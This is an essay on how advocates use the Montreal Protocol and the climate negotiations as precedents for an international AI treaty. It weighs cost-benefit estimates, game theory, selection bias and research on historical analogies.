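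Most listeners want to know whether governments can agree about AI, and a precedent helps answer that only if it is similar in the relevant ways. In *Similarity and Possibility*, Roca-Royes (2017) proposes that people learn what could happen to a thing from what has happened to similar things. If a 20-tonne lorry crosses an old bridge safely, another lorry of that weight can presumably cross too, even if it is a different colour. The crossing doesn't show that the bridge can hold a 40-tonne lorry, even one from the same factory. For treaties, the equivalent of weight is whatever makes agreement difficult, which nobody can measure directly. An advocate who cites the Montreal Protocol to show that an AI treaty is feasible needs some reason to think that AI is not much harder to control than CFCs were.

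An analogy can also give people a reason to take an idea seriously without making it probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the modal conception of plausibility and recommends keeping it separate from the probabilistic one. Meadows did so in 1987, when she wrote that the ozone pact was "no proof that humankind has learned to handle global environmental threats" but that it showed a workable world was "definitely possible". Advocates today could say the same with very little risk of being wrong.

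A warning claim requires more knowledge of the cause, but it doesn't require that the harm be likely. This matters for the word "should" in the conclusion. The philosopher Carl Hempel (1981), in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*, discussed how much evidence people need before they act on a belief, and argued that it depends on the cost of being wrong. One of his examples is a drug company that has tested a sample of tablets and is 75 per cent sure that the whole batch is safe and effective. He assigned made-up values to the possible results:

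| | The batch is good | The batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the tablets | +200 | −1,000 |
| Withhold them | −60 | +300 |

The expected value of selling is 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −100. (Hempel's text gives −150, an arithmetic error that does not affect the decision.) The expected value of withholding is 0.75 × (−60) + 0.25 × 300 = +30. The company should withhold the tablets, although they are probably fine.

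By the same reasoning, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely can still favour acting early. It can also make sense to work for a treaty that will probably fail, if success would be valuable enough. So the advocate's advice does not depend on a confident forecast about whether a catastrophe will happen or whether a treaty will succeed.

The case for early action depends on the values in the table, and the two precedents don't provide those values for AI. Replacing CFCs turned out to be cheap, so acting on a false alarm would have cost little. Restricting AI unnecessarily could mean giving up much more. In the 2023 interview in which he warned against delay, Hassabis also said that AI could be "one of the most important and beneficial technologies ever invented" (reproduced on the website OODA Loop). Those who expect large benefits from AI need a stronger reason to restrict it than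 governments needed to restrict CFCs in spray cans. The numbered argument therefore needs another premise, that the harm early action would probably prevent outweighs the benefits it would give up.

### Counting both cases in the same sum

The partner in the kitchen example was consistent in using both neighbours' stories, because late cabinets can hold up a kitchen and kitchens can also be finished in five weeks. Similarly, delay can harm the world and early action can be possible. An advocate can believe both and mention whichever answers the objection at hand.

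The climate record shows that delay does harm, but it is also evidence that governments fail to coordinate even when scientists have warned them for decades. The more closely AI resembles climate change, the more seriously an advocate has to take that failure when judging the chances of an AI treaty.

Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, showed how true evidence can support opposite forecasts. In a slightly simplified version of one of his examples, one urn contains 99 white balls and one black ball, and 999 other urns contain only black balls. Someone chooses an urn at random, gets the mostly white one, and is about to draw a ball from it. Two true descriptions of this draw give very different chances of a white ball. Given only that the ball will come from the mostly white urn, the chance is 99 per cent. Given only that the person chose one of the thousand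 urns at random, the chance is 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.1 per cent.

Hempel's solution was the requirement of total evidence, a rule he took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Anyone judging how probable something is must use all the relevant evidence they have. Here they know which ticket came up, so 99 per cent is the right answer. Hempel thought it irrational to base a decision on evidence one knows to be "selectively biased".

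The rule does allow people to leave out evidence that makes no difference. Carnap wrote c(h, e) for the degree to which evidence e confirms a hypothesis h. A person who already has evidence e₁ may ignore further evidence e₂ if

c(h, e₁ · e₂) = c(h, e₁),

which means that h is just as well confirmed with e₂ as without it.

Advocates who cite only the ozone record as evidence that governments will agree on binding limits for AI in time are treating the climate record as irrelevant to that question. If they have also used climate change to warn about AI, they should explain why it is relevant to the warning but not to the prospects for agreement. One coherent explanation is that AI might share the feature that makes climate delay so harmful without sharing the features that make climate agreements so difficult. That is a substantial claim about AI, which they would have to argue for.

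Hempel also noted that deductive arguments satisfy the requirement automatically, because a valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns. The ozone treaty refutes "governments never agree" by deduction, since one counterexample disproves a universal claim, and the climate failure cannot undo that. A forecast is inductive, so more evidence can always change it.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of evidence matters. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success from a few past trials. If s of n trials succeeded, the next one has a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2). Counting ozone alone as one success in one trial gives two-thirds, and counting climate change alone as one failure gives one-third. Counting both gives one-half, the same as with no trials at all. The formula assumes that the cases are comparable, and it requires a crude yes-or-no coding that misrepresents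 both of them. Still, it is a fair indication of how little a forecaster learns from one success and one failure.

One objection to Carnap's rule is that nobody follows it completely. *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence* observes that statisticians often leave out data because using all of it would be unwieldy, and suggests that something is wrong with the ideal. The objection may hold for large experiments, but it doesn't excuse a speaker who knows of two treaties and mentions only the convenient one.

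Hassabis's two statements are a useful test because he cited climate change in both, once for a warning claim and once for a forecasting claim. *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023) reported that in October 2023 he wanted the world to act immediately against dangers that included help with making bioweapons. Climate change only partly supports this, by showing that governments can be slow to act on a serious global problem and that people can suffer as a result. But the harm from carbon dioxide builds up over decades, whereas someone could misuse a powerful AI system within days of getting hold of it, so the case for acting immediately has to rest on what AI systems can do.

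In February 2025, while judging the prospects for cooperation, he mentioned climate change and added, "That doesn't bode well", according to Axios. This is a forecast, although he put no number on it. To his credit, he still considered the climate record after it became discouraging. He also had more recent evidence in the American and British refusals at the summit.

However, Hassabis does not mention ozone in the remarks that Axios published. The requirement of total evidence applies to pessimists too, so he must count the Montreal Protocol when he predicts difficulty, just as campaigners must count the climate negotiations when they predict success. Including it should have made him somewhat more hopeful. How much more depends on whether limiting AI is more like replacing CFCs or giving up fossil fuels.

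## Why ozone policy succeeded faster than climate policy

Ozone depletion and climate change look almost like a natural experiment. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) listed seven things they have in common. In both cases, for instance, many countries release long-lived gases, no country can solve the problem alone, rich countries did most of the early damage, and future generations face most of the risk. If governments acted early on ozone and late on climate, the early start may explain why ozone policy worked. That would give AI risk advocates a stronger argument than either case provides alone.

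### The method of difference

John Stuart Mill described this kind of reasoning in 1843 and called it the method of difference. An investigator compares a case in which something happens with one in which it doesn't. If the two cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance must be the cause or a necessary part of it. A baker who makes two loaves with the same flour and oven but leaves the yeast out of one knows why that loaf is flat. If the flat loaf also had different flour and a cooler oven, the baker can't be sure.

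Ozone and climate change differ in much more than timing, and by one measure their timing was similar. Governments took ten years to get from the first UN plan of action on ozone, in 1977, to a protocol with binding limits, and nine years to get from a 1988 UN General Assembly resolution on climate change to the Kyoto Protocol. Climate policy looks much slower when measured from the science, since Sunstein dates an early paper on global warming to 1896. But governments may have moved quickly on ozone because the problem was cheap to fix, in which case the low cost explains both the early start and the success.

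Some narrower comparisons come closer to what Mill had in mind, because they hold the date roughly constant:

- In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans but not in refrigerators. The chemicals and the scientific warning were the same, but spray cans were easier to give up.
- European governments had the same evidence in those years and rejected similar rules. Britain earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFC exports, and Sunstein reports that one large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, heavily influenced its government.
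- In December 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which has no penalty for missing a pledge. Ten months later, at Kigali, they agreed binding cuts in HFCs. Both agreements are about warming, but HFCs come from a few industries that could switch to other chemicals.

None of these cases is a perfect experiment either, but in each one governments faced the same hazard at about the same time and responded differently, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

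### What each treaty was worth to the United States

Sunstein argues that the United States largely decided the fate of both treaties, acting on its perceived interests. The table gives the estimates he used, in billions of dollars.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
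| Kyoto cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

Each dollar the United States spent on the Montreal Protocol would bring back an estimated $170, mostly by preventing skin cancer and cataracts, compared with less than four cents for each dollar spent on Kyoto. The ozone estimates are from the US Environmental Protection Agency, in 1985 dollars. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto estimates from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in 1990 dollars.

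American politics followed the same pattern. Ronald Reagan's officials disagreed about ozone until a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even on the industry's estimate of the cost. In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to urge Reagan to seek deep cuts. Ten years later it voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Party politics is a poor explanation for the difference, because Reagan, a Republican, ratified the ozone treaty, while Bill Clinton, a Democrat, never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. Nor were Americans always less willing than Europeans to sign environmental treaties, since the United States pushed harder for ozone controls and Europe pushed harder for climate controls.

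The $12 billion measures only what Kyoto would have achieved, which is much less than the value of stopping climate change. Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to lower the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C, because it set modest limits for rich countries and none for developing ones. They also thought the largest emitters had relatively little to lose from warming. They estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost the United States 0.45 per cent of its national income and China 0.22 per cent, compared with 4.93 per cent for India.

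Other economists have put the damage much higher. The Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006, estimated total losses at 5 to 20 per cent of world output. If Kyoto's benefits rise in proportion to climate damage, then by a rough calculation damage would have to be about 27 times the Nordhaus and Boyer estimate for the United States to break even. For the world as a whole, they put benefits at $96 billion and costs at up to $338 billion, so damage would have to be about 3.5 times their estimate. The higher estimates could therefore make Kyoto worthwhile for the world but not for the United States.

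The two sets of figures are also not quite comparable. Economists use a discount rate to reduce the value of later benefits, and Sunstein notes that the ozone analysis, which counted deaths as far ahead as 2165, used a fairly low rate. A lower rate would greatly raise the benefits of climate policy too. Some of the contrast in the table therefore comes from how the benefits were counted, though probably not all of it.

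Sunstein used the figures, without endorsing them, to show what influential people believed when they made their decisions. Later damage estimates can't change what senators believed in 1997, but they do matter to anyone who wants to know which problem was really worth solving. Sunstein also warned that he had "only two data points" and should be careful about general conclusions.

Daniel Magraw, then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, replied to a shorter version of the article. He criticised the reliance on cost-benefit analysis and argued that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much wider the response has to be (Magraw 2008). The second criticism makes timing a less likely explanation, because it adds another large difference between the cases.

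### Acting alone and acting together

A simple game shows why costs matter. Suppose two countries share an atmosphere, and each can either cut its emissions or do nothing. A cut by either country is worth 5 to each of them, but only the country that makes the cut pays for it. A cut costs 2 in the ozone game and 7 in the climate game. The table shows the result for one country.

| | Ozone game | Climate game |
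|---|---|---|
| Neither country acts | 0 | 0 |
| It acts alone | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 7 = −2 |
| Only the other country acts | 5 | 5 |
| Both act | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 7 = 3 |

In the ozone game, acting leaves a country 3 better off whatever the other does, so both act without needing a treaty. In the climate game, which economists call a prisoners' dilemma, acting leaves a country 2 worse off whatever the other does. Neither acts, and each gets 0 instead of the 3 it would get if both acted.

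Starting the climate game ten years earlier would not by itself remove each country's temptation to leave emissions cuts to others. Countries would have to use the extra years to make cuts cheaper. If the cost fell from 7 to 4, each country would gain from cutting emissions even if no other country did.

The EPA estimated that the United States would gain $1,352 billion from acting alone, so it had reason to act whatever other countries did. But American cuts alone could not have saved the ozone layer. The EPA expected half the ozone to disappear by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the treaty. Other countries had weaker reasons to act. Developing countries wanted payment, and Sunstein suggests that those with mostly dark-skinned populations had less to fear from skin cancer.

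This may explain why Sunstein and the economist Scott Barrett seem to disagree. Sunstein denies that ozone was a prisoners' dilemma, whereas Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) lists protecting the ozone layer among problems that resemble one. Sunstein's view fits the United States, and Barrett's fits countries that would have preferred to let others pay.

The climate game also makes Kyoto look better than it was, because in the game both countries gain if both act. On the figures Sunstein used, the United States would lose from Kyoto even if everyone complied, though he thinks the world could gain from a well-designed climate treaty.

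Two-player games make international cooperation look easier than it is. Barrett calls it "a gross error" to assume only two players when there are about 190 countries. With three or more countries that can renegotiate, there may be no treaty that gets all of them to cooperate fully. He adds that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because stopping free riding then requires harsh penalties that countries may be unwilling to impose.

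### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

Countries can also use treaties to change their incentives, which is the central idea of Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005). Governments mostly look after their own interests, so a treaty has to make cooperation serve those interests. Barrett thinks most environmental treaties barely change what countries do, and that the Montreal Protocol is one of the few exceptions.

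The Protocol banned its members from trading ozone-depleting substances, and products containing them, with countries that stayed out. If a country in the climate game lost trade worth 4 by staying out of a treaty the other country had joined, its payoff from staying out would fall to 5 − 4 = 1. Joining would bring 3, so it would be better off joining. But if the other country had not joined, acting alone would still bring −2.

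The result is a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the other does, so both may join or both may stay out. Treaties often deal with this by taking effect only after enough countries have ratified them, so that no country has to go first. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to such a problem can at best produce a coordination game.

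Richer countries agreed to cover developing countries' extra cost of compliance so that joining left them no worse off, while the trade ban penalized those that stayed out. India had planned to expand its production of CFCs and at first refused to join. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it joined in 1992 because its potential export market was shrinking and the parties had promised to help pay for the change. By contrast, when India announced plans to double its coal production shortly before the Paris Agreement, the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders", according to Barrett.

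Kyoto's penalties were much weaker. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett 2009) pointed out that the country could refuse to accept a target for that period, or hold out for a generous one. In 2006 Canada's emissions were well above its Kyoto limit, and its government had given up on meeting the target.

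The Montreal Protocol's trade ban would be hard to copy for climate change. Its members had good reason to carry out their threat, since they feared that CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty. A similar ban for greenhouse gases would have to take account of how factories made each product and where their electricity came from. The Montreal negotiators considered restricting goods made using CFCs but not containing them, but experts later decided this was impractical. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also doubted that countries would see strong trade restrictions over climate change as credible or legitimate.

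Some economists have argued that treaties like the Montreal Protocol only commit countries to what they would have done anyway. Many countries cut their CFC use earlier and further than the treaty required, which is some evidence for this view. In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Sunstein suggests that the negotiations may have caused some of the early cuts by spreading information and giving companies advance warning. The Protocol probably changed behaviour, but it's unclear by how much.

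### Did DuPont already have a substitute?

Solomon recalled on Your Undivided Attention that perhaps a dozen companies made CFCs, mostly in the United States, Europe and Japan. DuPont, the largest, resisted regulation for years. One of its executives told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative". But in 1986 DuPont supported an international freeze.

Solomon calls it "an urban myth" that DuPont already had substitutes and wanted a treaty to clear the market for them. She said the companies knew other options existed but had nothing ready to sell. The popular explanation goes back to the negotiations, when European officials speculated that American producers had secretly developed substitutes.

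Sunstein's account falls between the two. American producers began looking for substitutes after the public concern and regulation of the 1970s, and by 1986 they had apparently made significant progress. He thinks DuPont's exact motives are unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, the publicity was bad, and American companies probably expected to do better than their foreign rivals in a market for replacements.

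The dispute matters because it changes the explanation for the treaty's success. If DuPont had finished products, the treaty succeeded mainly because engineers had solved the problem before it was signed. If DuPont had only promising research, the rules of the 1970s helped start the work and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish it. The second explanation fits the evidence better. It is also more encouraging for advocates of early action, although it still depends on substitutes being feasible to develop.

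As Barrett observed in 2009, CFC producers were also the companies best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty created a new market for them when it closed the old one. Oil companies have no similar advantage in making solar panels.

### Personal, perceptible and practical

Solomon puts more weight on the public. In MIT News' *What past environmental success can teach us about solving the climate crisis*, she argues that environmental action succeeds when a problem is personal, perceptible and practical. Ozone loss was personal because people feared skin cancer, and perceptible because anyone could understand the coloured satellite images of the hole. It was practical because people could help, for example by buying a stick deodorant instead of a spray. She said on the podcast that lemon juice and water could replace CFCs as a cleaning fluid for some simple electronics.

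For a long time, climate change did worse on all three. In a poll Sunstein cited in 2007, Americans ranked it ninth among environmental problems, well below damage to the ozone layer. Solomon thinks that the public now perceives warming and feels personally threatened by it, and that opponents of action have therefore turned to calling the solutions impractical.

Solomon's three conditions describe the American reaction to spray cans well, but they explain the international agreements less well. Europeans faced the same risk of skin cancer and at first showed little interest. Solomon recalled hardly any popular demand for the Kigali Amendment, which industry and environmental groups both supported. She also drew the conditions from five success stories, and failed campaigns may have met them too.

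The word "practical" probably matters most, and it overlaps with Sunstein's point about cost. Consumers gave up spray cans quickly because it was no great sacrifice. Giving up petrol or gas heating in the 1990s would have been a much bigger one.

### Did ozone only look easy afterwards?

Cheap substitutes were partly a result of regulation, so advocates of early action have a good argument that ozone may look like an easy problem only because governments solved it. On this view, it is unfair to excuse slow climate policy by saying that ozone was easier.

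The Montreal Protocol's development supports the reply. Its technical panel identified alternatives, the parties scheduled a phase-out, and the prospect of more phase-outs gave companies a reason to find the next alternative. Solomon said the first version of the treaty was not very onerous for the companies, and that within three years they were ready to halve production. She told a similar story about the American Clean Air Act of 1970, which required car makers to cut certain emissions by 90 per cent. The car makers protested that this was impossible, but they achieved it somewhat late.

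Solar panels have also become cheaper. Barrett (2022) cites an estimate that public and private research accounts for 59 per cent of the fall in cost, economies of scale for 22 per cent, and learning by doing for 7 per cent. He suggests that research could turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. If governments had spent more on research in the 1980s, climate change might have looked easier to address by the time of Kyoto.

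Forecasts made before the Montreal Protocol, when nobody knew the outcome, support the hindsight objection. Ozone did not look like an easy problem in the 1970s. Scientists expected an ozone loss of only about 5 per cent over a century, and European companies warned that regulation could eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. In 1982 some American negotiators said that, knowing what they knew by then, they would not have banned CFCs in spray cans. The official American cost forecast of $21 billion also proved too high, according to Sunstein, because new technology lowered the cost.

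The ozone treaty later made protecting the ozone layer cheaper, but American officials could see beforehand that the treaty was well worth the money. Costs would have had to be about 170 times higher than forecast to cancel the benefits the EPA expected for the United States, and about 65 times higher to make acting alone a mistake. The Council of Economic Advisers also judged the treaty favourably, using the industry's own cost estimates.

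By 1987 American producers had lived with restrictions for almost a decade, so the forecast may already reflect some of the benefits of early regulation. The forecast is good evidence that the Montreal Protocol did not create the favourable balance, but weaker evidence that the rules of the 1970s did not.

Cost forecasts for Kyoto varied far more. An early Clinton administration analysis put the extra energy cost at $70 to $110 a year for an average family by 2010, while an industry-funded study put the total cost at $2,700 per household, a figure Sunstein considers wildly inflated. For the United States as a whole, Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates ranged from $91 billion with global trading of emission permits to $852 billion without effective trading. Because the range was so wide, opponents could always cite a frightening estimate, and nobody could be confident that it was wrong.

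Hindsight exaggerates the gap between the two problems, but climate change was probably still the harder one from the start. Barrett wrote in 2009 that incremental innovation had been enough for ozone, whereas climate change would require breakthrough technologies. Coal plants last for forty or fifty years, and almost every part of the economy used fossil fuels.

### How much timing explains

Timing explains a good deal about the damage, because CFCs and carbon dioxide both accumulate in the air, but much less about why governments reached an effective agreement on ozone and not on climate. The United States expected to gain a lot from protecting the ozone layer and to lose from Kyoto, and the ozone treaty included a trade ban that would be hard to copy for greenhouse gases. Starting the Kyoto negotiations ten years earlier would not have directly changed either fact.

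An early start could still have helped indirectly, by giving companies and governments more time to make clean energy cheap, but only if they had used that time to fund research or if rules had made companies look for alternatives. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how large the effect would have been.

The ozone record supports the claim that early, fairly modest rules can make stricter ones cheaper later, at least when substitutes are within reach. An advocate who says that ozone policy succeeded because governments acted early is claiming too much.

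## When choosing a precedent becomes biased

An advocate could describe both cases accurately, down to the weak first version of the Montreal Protocol, and still mislead people by choosing those two cases out of all the ones available. Critics tend to call this cherry-picking, but the word covers several different problems. The couple planning a kitchen could run into any of these:

- They may not know which past renovations theirs most resembles. This is the reference class problem.
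- They may ask only people who invite them round to see a finished kitchen, and so never hear from the household that is still cooking in the garage. This is selection on the outcome.
- One partner may know of twelve late jobs and mention only the quick one. This is cherry-picking in the strict sense.
- A kitchen salesman may also mention only the quick one, but the couple know that he is there to sell kitchens. This is open advocacy.

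Only the partner who hides the late jobs is deceiving anyone, but the couple could end up with a bad estimate in all four situations.

### Too many classes to choose from

A fifty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to two groups with different life expectancies. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every leading theory of probability faces the problem of choosing between such groups. He suggested that a probability always depends on what one takes as given, so the figures for smokers and for runners can both be correct. Even if they are, the person's doctor still has to decide which one to act on.

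A treaty to limit AI would likewise belong to several classes. It would be an agreement about a global hazard, a restriction on a profitable industry and, since armies use AI, a kind of arms control. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can test different groupings to see which best predicts deaths, but nobody can do that for a single AI treaty.

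Two honest people can therefore draw different base rates from the same history. A speaker is at fault only for presenting one reference class as if it were the only one.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Bias from choosing cases by their outcome is easier to spot. In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars who wanted to know why a few developing countries had grown so fast often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers' organisations, and many of these scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

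In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) checked this against a much wider set of developing countries. She scored labour repression in each country from 1 (free unions and fairly common strikes) to 4 (unions banned or fully controlled by the government, or very severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth and, if anything, the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

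Within East Asia alone, the figure was 56 per cent, which may be why specialists on the region found the theory convincing. But East Asia had grown unusually fast, so choosing the region also meant choosing by outcome. Geddes showed that nobody could have learned from the five successes whether the theory was true. She didn't claim to have disproved it, because a study that allowed for other influences on growth might still find a link.

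Admirers of the ozone treaty can make the same mistake. The hosts of Your Undivided Attention admired its modest start and its expert panels, but the climate negotiations also started modestly and had an expert panel. Those features may have helped with ozone, but they can't explain why ozone policy did better.

Someone who studies climate change and ozone together can at least compare a disappointing case with a successful one. Geddes discusses a more ambitious comparison, the sociologist Theda Skocpol's book on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Skocpol also looked at countries that had avoided revolution, such as Japan and Prussia, which Geddes considers a step in the right direction. But Skocpol made no such comparison for her claim that military pressure from abroad sets off revolutionary crises. Geddes tested that claim on Latin American countries with the social structure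 that Skocpol thought necessary for a revolution. She found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the next twenty years, one defeat followed by a revolution, and two revolutions without a recent defeat.

Pairs of cases have a further weakness in how they are chosen. Gisselquist's *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* reports that political scientists often admit to choosing their cases for practical reasons and justifying the comparison afterwards. Ozone and climate change are a natural pair because they are famous and ended differently. This makes the contrast interesting, but it doesn't make the two cases a fair sample of global problems.

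The date at which a story ends also matters. Geddes's example is the economist Albert Hirschman, who suggested that rival groups in Chile would eventually see the futility of the contest that kept prices rising. His figures ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation. By the mid-1970s, Chile had hyperinflation. Climate projections carry a similar risk. Anyone who stopped at UNEP's 2025 report would have missed that the warming expected under countries' pledges rose the next year.

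Geddes still values studies of selected cases for showing in detail how something came about and for suggesting possible causes. The ozone story can likewise give anyone drafting an AI treaty the idea of a trade ban or a fund for poorer countries, although they would need other cases to find out how often such measures work.

### How a search weakens the evidence

A calculation shows how much selection can matter. Suppose there are 20 past attempts at joint action that someone could cite as precedents for AI. A listener is undecided whether such attempts succeed 50 per cent of the time or only 10 per cent. The listener then hears about one success.

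The listener should use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to compare how likely this news was under each hypothesis. If the speaker picked one of the 20 cases at random, the chance of picking a success was 50 per cent under the first hypothesis and 10 per cent under the second, so the news favours the first by 5 to 1.

If the speaker instead went through all 20 looking for a success, the listener would hear about one unless every attempt had failed. Under the second hypothesis, the chance that all 20 failed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the speaker had an 88 per cent chance of finding a success. Under the first hypothesis, finding one was practically certain.

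| | Random case | Search through all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing about a success if 50% succeed | 50% | Over 99.99% |
| Chance of hearing about a success if 10% succeed | 10% | 88% |
| Odds in favour of the 50% hypothesis | 5 to 1 | 1.14 to 1 |
| Listener's belief in it, starting from 50% | 83% | 53% |

The same true story changes the listener's estimate by 33 percentage points in one case, but by only 3 when the speaker searched for an example to support the argument. An example found that way is almost useless for forecasting.

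Searching for a favourable example does not weaken the claim that joint action is possible. One real success refutes the hypothesis that joint action never succeeds, however the speaker found it, because if that hypothesis were true, no search would turn up a success. A success found by searching is also fairly good evidence against extreme pessimism. A search of 20 cases would turn up at least one success 18 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of attempts succeeded, and 88 per cent of the time if 10 per cent did, so finding one favours the higher rate by nearly 5 to 1.

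A longer list of successes helps only if there were few attempts. PauseAI's list has eight. If there had been 20 attempts, eight successes would be very strong evidence against a 10 per cent success rate. But in 200 attempts, a 10 per cent rate would almost always produce at least eight successes.

A full count would be far more informative than any example. If the speaker reported that exactly 2 of the 20 attempts had succeeded, that would favour the 10 per cent hypothesis by nearly 1,600 to 1. The calculation treats the attempts as independent and equally relevant to AI, which real treaties are not, so the numbers are only illustrative.

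The choice of a precedent can be biased even when the speaker hasn't deliberately searched for one that supports their argument. The Montreal Protocol is famous largely because it worked, and most people have never heard of the treaties that achieved little. An honest speaker who mentions the first environmental treaty that comes to mind is therefore choosing from a sample that other people have already filtered by outcome.

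### Two questions for the speaker

Listeners can't observe how a speaker found an example, but they can ask whether the speaker would have cited it if it had ended the other way, and whether the speaker mentions cases that point in the other direction.

If the answer to the first question is no, the speaker has chosen the precedent for its outcome. That is fine for showing that something can happen, but a listener judging a forecast also needs the contrary cases. For a warning such as "delay does harm", these are delays that did no harm, and the speaker should be able to explain why AI differs from them.

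The table applies the questions to some documented uses of climate change and ozone. The answers in the second column are judgements, because nobody knows what a speaker would have said if history had gone differently.

| Speaker and precedent | Chosen for its outcome? | Mentions contrary evidence? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, ozone | Yes | Yes, differences from AI, and a warning not to expect an easy treaty | Fair, since he claims only that such a treaty is thinkable |
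| PauseAI, ozone | Yes | No failed attempts | Fair as proof of possibility, no use as a forecast |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, ozone | Yes | Not in the organisers' answer | Biased, because the organisers make a claim about frequency |
| Your Undivided Attention, ozone | Yes | Climate change, as a partial success | Fair against the belief that nobody can stop the AI race |
| Hassabis in 2023, climate change | Probably | No harmless delays | Fair as a warning if delay on AI does similar harm |
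| Hassabis in 2025, climate change | Probably not | Not ozone | Incomplete as a forecast |

The last verdict is fairly mild because Hassabis kept citing climate change after it stopped helping his case. An outsider can hardly get better evidence that a speaker isn't choosing precedents just for convenience.

The clearest failure is the red lines campaigners' claim that humanity has "consistently" come together in the face of such risks. They could have avoided the problem by writing "sometimes".

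None of this shows that the campaigners cherry-picked in the strict sense, which means knowing about relevant failures and leaving them out. They may simply have been thinking of the best-known treaties.

### How people choose analogies

Psychologists have found that irrelevant details can make people treat one case like another. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They rated a player higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

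In a third experiment, 42 political science students recommended a response to an imaginary international crisis. Some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during the Vietnam War. The relevant facts were the same in both versions, but students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response.

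The experiment had only 42 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and related experiments have had mixed results. In *War Cues and Foreign Policy Acts*, Beer, Healy and colleagues (1987) reminded some people of the slaughter of the First World War and others of Allied weakness before the Second. The effect on their foreign policy choices depended on their personalities.

*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) tested whether lessons from history change what people expect to happen. Participants read that the Second World War resulted from either harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich in 1938. They then read a fake newspaper article that described American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either uncompromising or conciliatory. If the lessons changed expectations, people who had read about Versailles would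 expect a worse outcome from an uncompromising policy, and people who had read about Munich would expect one from a conciliatory policy.

The first study, of 132 students in Belgium, seemed to support this. On a scale from −100 to 100, students were about 12 points more pessimistic when the policy matched the mistake they had read about. In a repeat with 392 people in Britain, the average difference was close to zero. Across all four experiments, the effect was only 0.08 standard deviations, but it rose to 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the current situation. Few people know much about how governments might control AI, so the larger figure may be a better guide to how the public responds to AI precedents.

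Analogies seem to do more for a leader's credibility. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans, in which a president sometimes justified a foreign policy decision with a historical analogy. The perception that the president had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points with the analogy. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert assessments, worked just as well. If the same is true of AI, campaigners could rely less on precedents without becoming less persuasive.

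Leaders may also persuade themselves with the precedents they choose. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Khong asked whether American officials used historical analogies to decide what to do in Vietnam in 1965 or only to justify decisions they had already made. He studied declassified records, interviewed former officials and compared the options they considered with those each analogy would have supported.

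Khong concluded that analogies did shape the decisions, and that the Korean War had the most influence. The Korean analogy was a reason to defend South Vietnam, but also a reason not to attack the North too hard, because China might intervene as it had in Korea in 1950. This helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation over harsher options. George Ball, a senior official who opposed the escalation, compared Vietnam with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but failed to persuade his colleagues.

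The political scientist Gavan Duffy objected that Khong's book gave too little weight to structure, the wider circumstances that limit what leaders can do. Khong (2002), in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options*, replied that Duffy had not judged the book by the outcomes it set out to explain. The Cold War may well explain why Johnson intervened, while the Korean analogy helps explain the form the intervention took.

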